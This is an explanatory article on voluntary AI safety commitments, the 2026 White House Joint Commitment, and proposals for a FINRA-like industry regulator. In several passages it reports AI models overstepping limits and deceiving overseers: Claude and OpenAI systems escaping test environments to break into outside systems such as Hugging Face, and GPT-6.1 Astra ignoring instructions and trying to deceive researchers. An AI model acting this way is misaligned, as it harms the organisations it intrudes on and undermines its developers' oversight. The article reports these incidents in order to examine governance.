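# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the case for industry-wide oversight

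## What voluntary AI safety commitments are

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI developers make about the safety of their systems when no law requires them to. The promises include testing a system for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and letting outsiders examine it. Most date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments had almost no laws written for the technology. Companies publish some commitments on their own and sign others jointly, usually at a government-hosted event. The most recent joint promise in the United States, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, dates from 29 September 2026, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

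The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Its abilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok), and China has several more. Their commitments deal mainly with rare but severe harms, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or pursuing an aim its makers never intended. A model that reliably does what its developers intend is called "aligned".

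### Evaluations, safety frameworks and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, testers may give it a few hundred questions about laboratory work that went wrong and compare its answers with those of virologists. To test its hacking ability, they may put it in a simulated company network and record how far it gets. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better instructions or extra software tools sometimes bring out an ability that the first test missed. Developers run most evaluations on their own models, though some also invite outside testers.

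Companies use safety frameworks to say how they will act on test results, which have no consequences by themselves. A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

In an independent audit, an outside party checks a company's claims against evidence, using a stated standard. Unlike evaluators, who examine the model, auditors examine the company. They check whether it ran the tests it described, whether its safeguards work, and whether anyone dealt with the problems that turned up. Financial auditors compare a firm's accounts with published accounting rules, so two auditors looking at the same books should reach roughly the same view. AI safety has few such agreed rules, and people in the field often use "audit" loosely for any testing by outsiders.

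### Who writes the rules, who checks them and who punishes a breach

Voluntary commitments are a form of self-regulation, in which companies write and apply their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. The debate also often covers supervised self-regulation and statutory oversight. In supervised self-regulation, an industry body (a self-regulatory organisation) writes and enforces rules for its members, and a government agency can overrule it. In statutory oversight, a legislature sets the rules.

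| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company, alone or with its competitors | The company, or an outsider that it chooses and pays | Nobody with a legal mandate to do so; customers, investors, staff and the press may react |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, subject to a government agency | The industry body's inspectors, with the agency watching them | The industry body, through fines or expulsion; the agency can step in |
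| Statutory oversight | A legislature, and the agency to which it leaves the detail | The agency, or auditors whom the law requires | The agency or a court |

American stockbrokers work under supervised self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes their rules and disciplines them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews the rules and the penalties. Aircraft makers work under statutory oversight, although the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Because real arrangements are often mixtures, it helps to ask the three questions separately about any proposal.

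A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that sign it, and a company can usually withdraw. Industry-wide oversight means supervising every developer above a set threshold, whether or not the developer agrees. A statute can do this directly, and an industry body can do so if the law makes membership compulsory. California and the European Union have already written parts of the earlier voluntary commitments into law.

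### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft and insider threats, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Finally, they promised to develop watermarks or similar tools for identifying AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research harms to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and use advanced AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

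The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market. The companies meant all the commitments to last until regulation on much the same subjects came into force, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Some of the eight are also much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report alongside a new model, but whether it gave "priority" to research on bias is close to a matter of opinion. This made the companies' compliance hard for researchers to score later.

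The next large set came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international, and included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral AI of France, Samsung, and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, as well as most of the large American developers. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models throughout their life, define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

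The Seoul signatories went further than the 2023 group in one respect. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A company that keeps this promise may have to shelve a product that was very expensive to develop. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two developers could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

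### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first of the well-known frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within the year. The documents use different terms but share a conditional structure, in which the company commits to certain actions if a model reaches certain capabilities. Each lists dangerous capabilities, typically in biology and chemistry, hacking, and the automation of AI research. For each capability, the company describes a threshold at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It then describes the evaluations that would detect a model nearing that threshold, the safeguards it would add, and who in the company decides.

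For example, the version of Anthropic's framework in force in May 2025 set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter tier of protection, which it called AI Safety Level 3. This tier required security controls intended to stop criminal groups and similar attackers from stealing the model's weights, and defences that would hold up against people persistently trying to get weapons advice out of the model.

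Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4 before releasing it that month. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon did markedly better with the model's help than with the internet alone. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to for earlier models, so it put the stricter tier in place as a precaution. The tier's measures included separate programs that monitored conversations in real time and blocked dangerous answers, payments to outsiders who found ways around the blocks, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

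The example also shows how much the company decides for itself. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged whether help was "significant". It used that freedom cautiously here. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have read similar results as reassuring while technically complying with its framework, or rewritten the framework before applying it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

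On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump met the leaders of large American AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a new commitment. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while other accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name comes from a change in official vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence"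 here refers to AI broadly. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and the accord has no special provisions for such a system.

The premise of the text is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four commitments follow, which Mascellino sets out in full:

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
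2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

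The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The agreement states only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories committed themselves regardless.

Mascellino links the phrase about hacking to recent disclosures from three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. In the best-known case, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

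Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips others use to train their models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this time, nor did any developer based outside the United States.

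The signatory that most September reports called xAI is the same one that December reports usually called SpaceX. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now uses the name SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware listed Musk under that name in September.

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding". The phrase has no settled legal meaning, and nothing else in the accord gives it one. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. No agency is responsible for checking whether companies comply, and the text contains no penalty for those that don't. Trump did mention the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but as bodies that could go after bad actors. He defended the arrangement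 partly by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

A company that breaks a promise it signed beside the president risks at least his displeasure and brief bad press. But in terms of the three questions above, the companies wrote or at least accepted the rule, they choose who checks it, and no one has undertaken to punish a breach.

Attendees described the result differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also spoke of a start, according to Duball. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the document charts a path toward a self-regulation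 standard and is in many ways a positive step, but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord uses the same layers of oversight that American companies have long used for financial reporting. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm checks both, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. In finance, the law backs this system. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required chief executives to certify their accounts personally and created a board to inspect the auditors. Accounting standards also define what counts as an error. The accord has no such law behind it and, so far, no such standards.

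The accord is more specific than its predecessors about how a company should organise itself, and less specific about what the company must achieve. It gives the board of directors a more definite role than the 2023 list or the Seoul text did. But its four commitments contain no capability thresholds and no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the developer cannot contain. They also omit the public reporting that the companies agreed to in 2023, so an auditor's findings could go no further than the board.

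### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported, has the director of national intelligence at its head and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force later met the six companies and agreed a timetable with them, and the White House published it on the social network X on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five items for each company:

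| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a committee of the board, to look at how well the company is complying |

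These are the first parts of the accord that an outsider could mark as done or not done, which is an improvement. But they are easy to satisfy, since a company could meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and posting a document on its website. Companies need only "aim" for the board meeting in January.

The largest gaps concern the auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The five items also don't specify what would make an auditor independent of the company that pays it, how much it may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. Oddly, the auditor should be in place a month before the minimum standards it would presumably audit against. There may be a good reason for this, since finding an auditor takes time and a good one could help improve the standards. But the standards are "internal",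 so unless the companies' regular meetings produce a common set, six auditors may assess the six companies against different standards.

Reports differ on how firm the timetable is. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. If there are none, "binding" can mean little more than that the dates are definite.

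In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British text that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. It contains ten broad statements on keeping AI safe, honest and under human control. LaCasse writes that it is unclear how binding they are.

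## The case for leaving safety to the companies

Supporters of self-regulation think the companies building frontier models should decide how to make them safe. They think a government may bring the companies together, publicise their promises and prosecute people who misuse their products, but shouldn't write the safety rules or decide which models may go on sale. The Joint Commitment follows this approach, and President Trump is its most powerful defender.

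Trump's reasons are mainly economic. At the signing, he praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" and said they "understand that they have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that day, he promised never to stifle a technology "bigger than the industrial revolution" and said the United States was "leading by a lot", according to the same reporters' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). He also wants unfettered development in order to outpace China, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and in May he had abandoned an earlier order on frontier AI that Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, considered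 about as mild as a serious government response could be.

These arguments suggest that regulation is expensive, but they would apply even if the companies were careless, so they don't show that self-policing makes AI safe. The companies' leaders also disagree about the danger. Rugaber and colleagues report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, by contrast, all called in September for safety measures to catch up. The safety case for self-regulation depends on four other arguments, about expertise, speed, experiment and harmonisation.

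### Companies know their models best

A developer's staff chose the training data, watched the model's behaviour change during training, and can run it without the safeguards in the version customers use. They can also search the records of what it did on a huge number of tasks. Officials who receive a finished model shortly before its release know much less about it. Trump made a version of this argument when he said that outsiders would struggle to get into such complex models.

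The companies' knowledge has gaps, though. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws pointed to reports of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from "going rogue", much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk. The government also has some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the things no private company can replicate. A developer can measure whether its model explains a step in making a nerve agent, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether that step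 is what has been stopping terrorists.

A more basic objection is that companies can know about a danger and still not act on it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored its own staff's concerns about security months before its systems broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. The companies' expertise is a good reason for them to run most of the tests. It is a much weaker reason for letting them decide how much risk everybody else should accept, since that isn't a technical question and the companies profit from accepting more risk.

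### Promises can change faster than statutes

New AI capabilities emerge faster than agencies can make rules, as BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for several industries, points out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*. If a legislature writes a particular test into law, models may have outgrown the test by the time the law takes effect, but a company can rewrite its safety framework in a week. The companies at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 explicitly reserved the freedom to change their approaches as the science evolved, provided that they explained the changes in public.

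Supporters also fear laws that would be hard to repeal. In May, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in the *Washington Examiner* that rigid rules could "smother" AI before people understand its benefits. Peter Wildeford's February 2025 essay, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act. Congress passed it to protect the environment, but its full reviews sometimes take more than four years and have held up clean energy projects.

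But a company can loosen a promise as quickly as it can tighten one. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that Google may have had good reasons, in which case the flexibility was useful. Still, if companies drop their promises under competitive pressure, people lose those protections when they most need them.

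Law can also be more flexible than this argument implies. A statute might require each developer to publish and follow a framework, but leave the tests to people who can update them. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, thinks standards may evolve well in private bodies close to daily practice, but he would still have Congress set fines for violating those standards. The speed argument is therefore strongest against detailed statutes and much weaker against a law that makes companies keep their current promises.

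### Voluntary practice can show what would work as law

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to regulation. First a company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did in 2023. Governments then persuade more companies to make similar non-binding promises, and the companies learn which practices work. Those practices become standard across the industry. If some developers still ignore them, or they prove too weak, a legislature can make them compulsory and add to them. Wildeford says aviation safety developed this way, with airlines adopting practices through industry associations that later formed the basis of federal rules.

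Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a similar case from cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies, and three years later a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. AI safety frameworks have also moved partway from voluntary to compulsory. Companies were already writing them when California required large developers to publish theirs. This is the best evidence for the argument from experiment, because the California legislature had existing frameworks to examine when it wrote the requirement.

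Many people who welcome voluntary commitments see them as temporary in this sense. In 2023, *Frontier AI regulation*, a paper partly written by OpenAI staff, called self-regulation "an important first step" and said government intervention would have to follow. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, takes much the same position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. This view is more modest than Trump's because anyone who holds it has to say when the trial period ends.

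Wildeford himself doubts that there is time for a long trial. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI models can go from guessing at a task to outperforming people at it in two or three years. Trial and error also works only if people can survive the errors. When the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania collapsed in 1911, 78 people died and the state passed its first dam safety law. An AI system that helped somebody start a pandemic might kill far more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns both of potentially irreversible harms and of early policy choices that are hard to undo. Starting with voluntary commitments is one such choice, because companies build their products and lobbying around whatever arrangement they have.

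Legislators can learn from an experiment only if someone records the results in a form that allows comparison. If the audits under the Joint Commitment follow different standards and stay private, Congress will learn little except that audits are possible. A federal law also may not come soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes one, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement on one "elusive".

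### One set of promises can cover many countries

A company can apply one safety policy wherever it sells, while a statute applies only within its jurisdiction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares American state bills with the EU AI Act and finds disagreement over key definitions and whom the rules should cover. A developer may have to check a model against several definitions of "frontier" and work out what it must report under each. At the Seoul summit, by contrast, companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed a single text. The SIIA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the summit's emphasis on aligned approaches as a way to bridge gaps between countries.

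The Seoul signatories agreed to a single text, but each sets its own thresholds. Wildeford joked that there seemed to be a rule against any two of their frameworks having the same name. The Joint Commitment then had a different set of signatories, all of them American, so voluntary promises can make a patchwork of their own.

Within one country, a national law would harmonise safety rules better than voluntary commitments would. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", but his remedy is a federal statute that overrides state laws. The harmonisation argument for voluntary commitments is stronger between countries, where no legislature can bind everyone and a treaty could take many years. Even there, the commitments cover only developers willing to sign.

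### Why companies might keep their word

All four arguments assume that companies will want to do what they promised. Supporters mention several pressures on companies to do so, including from customers. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies accepted that red-teaming was essential to "building successful products" and to public confidence. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its files has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions. Investors may care for similar reasons. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned them of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

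Reputation matters because a public promise gives journalists and campaigners something to hold a company to. Staff matter because the best researchers are scarce and can leave, and Google's 2018 pledge came after its employees protested. But Google later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, so this pressure has limits. The last incentive is the fear that broken promises will bring regulation. Wildeford thinks this fear can make self-regulation more than a "fig leaf", if governments and the public keep paying attention. Trump, the most prominent supporter of self-policing, weakens that fear whenever he promises never to restrain the industry.

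But competition gives developers a reason to do less safety work. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. If every developer tests carefully, they all benefit from public trust. But a developer that skips a month of testing gains a month on its rivals, which then have a reason to skip it too. Customers and investors may punish a company whose agent deletes their files, but they have much less reason to punish one whose model helps a stranger hurt other strangers, particularly if nobody can trace the harm to that model.

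### Londoño's assessment

Londoño welcomed the Joint Commitment in October but thought it left questions open. His August criticism of a separate scheme, the federal government's voluntary testing of new models, suggests what he thinks such arrangements have to settle. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), he objected that the public would not learn which companies the scheme covered, who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or what they found. He also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval would be liable for the resulting damage. For him, the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which it can't do if it is kept secret.

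Most of these questions also apply to the Joint Commitment's auditors. Someone who accepts Londoño's reasoning about government testing should want at least a summary of each auditor's findings, without details that would help attackers.

Londoño distrusts officials just as strongly. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models this summer, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States, although it had described its testing as voluntary. Anthropic could find no practical way to comply except to shut the models down, and it had to negotiate privately to get them back. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", worse in some ways than formal licensing because there are no published criteria and no appeal. He fears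 that any system of government approval will lead to political favouritism and regulatory capture, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on companies' promises either. He concludes that Congress should pass a law that confines officials to significant risks and puts checks on their power.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent example in favour of self-regulation is OpenAI's decision not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before the White House signing, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to alignment tests.

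OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that during testing the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are most serious in a model that works unsupervised.

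The decision shows that a company's internal tests can find serious misbehaviour before release, and that its managers will sometimes act on the results even when doing so hurts the business. No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop. Its safety team prevailed, which is evidence that safety teams at these companies are not only for show.

But OpenAI designed the tests, set the passing threshold and judged the result. Outsiders learned that a model failed, but they can't tell how many earlier models barely passed or whether a different evaluator would have failed those too. The cost to OpenAI is also hard to judge, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new flagship to sell. By November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) records in *AI #195*. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, two months after the Hugging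 Face break-in.

More importantly, a model that lies to its users and ignores instructions is a bad product, so safety and commercial interest largely agreed in the Astra decision. They conflict when a model obeys its users perfectly, including the few who want help with a weapon, and the Astra decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with such a model. That decision was also about release, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, before any question of selling the model arose.

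### What evidence would vindicate this view

The case for leaving safety to the companies would be stronger with examples of a company holding back a model that customers wanted, to protect people who weren't its customers, while a competitor sold something similar. A few such examples, with visible costs to the company, would support the case more than any number of models shelved because they didn't work properly.

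Supporters could also have outside testers with full access examine a random sample of the models that companies had approved, along with the ones they rejected. If the testers nearly always agreed with the companies' decisions, the expertise argument would look much stronger. Supporters could similarly check the argument from speed against revisions to safety frameworks. It would look stronger if companies tightened their thresholds as models improved and left them unchanged when a rival pulled ahead.

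A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that voluntary commitments work, because the worst harms are rare enough that careless companies could easily avoid one for that long. The largest developers also already answer to some binding rules in California and Europe, so it would be hard to credit a good record to voluntary promises. Wildeford's version of the case is easier to test. It predicts that companies will try out practices such as outside audits, publish enough for others to compare them, and accept a law based on the ones that work. The audits under the Joint Commitment give companies a chance to do this, if they let outsiders read the results.

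## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Some people who distrust voluntary promises also doubt that a government agency could write good safety rules for AI. They propose a form of supervised self-regulation, in which companies regulate one another through an industry body. Every frontier developer would have to join, and a public agency could overrule the body.

Thomas (2026) set out an early version of this case in April, while he was a student at Harvard Law School, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He starts with the competitive pressure to do less safety work. Anthropic blamed that pressure when it dropped a promise about new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas agrees with supporters of self-policing that the companies know most about their models and that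 statutes go out of date quickly. But he thinks a safety rule has to bind every competitor and that the government must have final authority over it.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Both plans were modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

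### How FINRA works

Every brokerage firm and its individual brokers must join FINRA before they can trade securities, and they have no alternative body to choose. Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations too, but a public company can pick the exchange whose rules it prefers. The Long-Term Stock Exchange recently filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). A company that disliked those standards could presumably list its shares elsewhere.

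FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of staff. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Thomas points out that even the slower route is much faster than passing a law.

FINRA's examiners inspect the firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Fees from the industry pay for all of this. FINRA's budget is about $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's.

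### What an AI version would need

In July, Thomas worked out the AI version in more detail and changed his mind about parts of it in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). He would have Congress require any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to join the industry body. He admits that this threshold measures the scale of training, not what the model can do, so it would miss a developer that got frontier results with less computing. He wants the supervising agency to adjust the threshold because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

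The rules might set a minimum period of testing before release, or require red-teaming and outside audits. In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model without doing this, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the developer.

Thomas would require a public agency to approve each rule and give it the final say on penalties, because American courts limit how far Congress may hand governmental power to private organisations. Lawyers still debate whether that would be enough. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on the question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas.

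Choosing the supervising agency is also difficult. Bessent's plan reportedly named the SEC, which has long supervised industry bodies. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological dangers. In April he wanted a new agency, but by July he preferred to build one around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

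Examiners would review a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, because OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The industry body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and the agency would keep its resources for large fines and suspensions. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The Cato Institute has outlined a looser version, in which independent technical organisations write the tests and accredited evaluators run them.

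Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for the body's staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas also proposed fees on developers at first, but he now prefers a levy on the companies that supply computing power, partly because a body with perhaps a dozen members would otherwise depend heavily on each of them for funding.

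### What the Frontier Model Forum lacks

In an April article, Thomas proposes giving the job to the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which large developers share information about risks. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). SpaceXAI has not joined, nor has any startup.

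The Forum lacks nearly every part of the FINRA model. No law requires developers to join, and no agency approves the Forum's recommendations. It has no legal power to inspect or fine members, so there is nothing to appeal, and it can't charge companies that don't join. It does give safety staff at rival companies a place to meet. Thomas proposes that Congress add the missing parts.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's proposed name and says the companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Without a statute, such a body could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but it would lack FINRA's power over its members, because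 a company facing a penalty could resign.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has already tried a scheme without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning, but each company chose its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Companies graded themselves every year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association expelled nobody for doing badly.

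In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and about 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

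Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The gap in yearly improvement was 0.045 on the study's scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. King and Lenox also found that after the programme started, the yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members.

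The study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did.

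The study also shows why a comparison group matters. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so anyone who looked only at that total could easily have credited the programme with the drop.

Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

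### INPO and the nuclear operators

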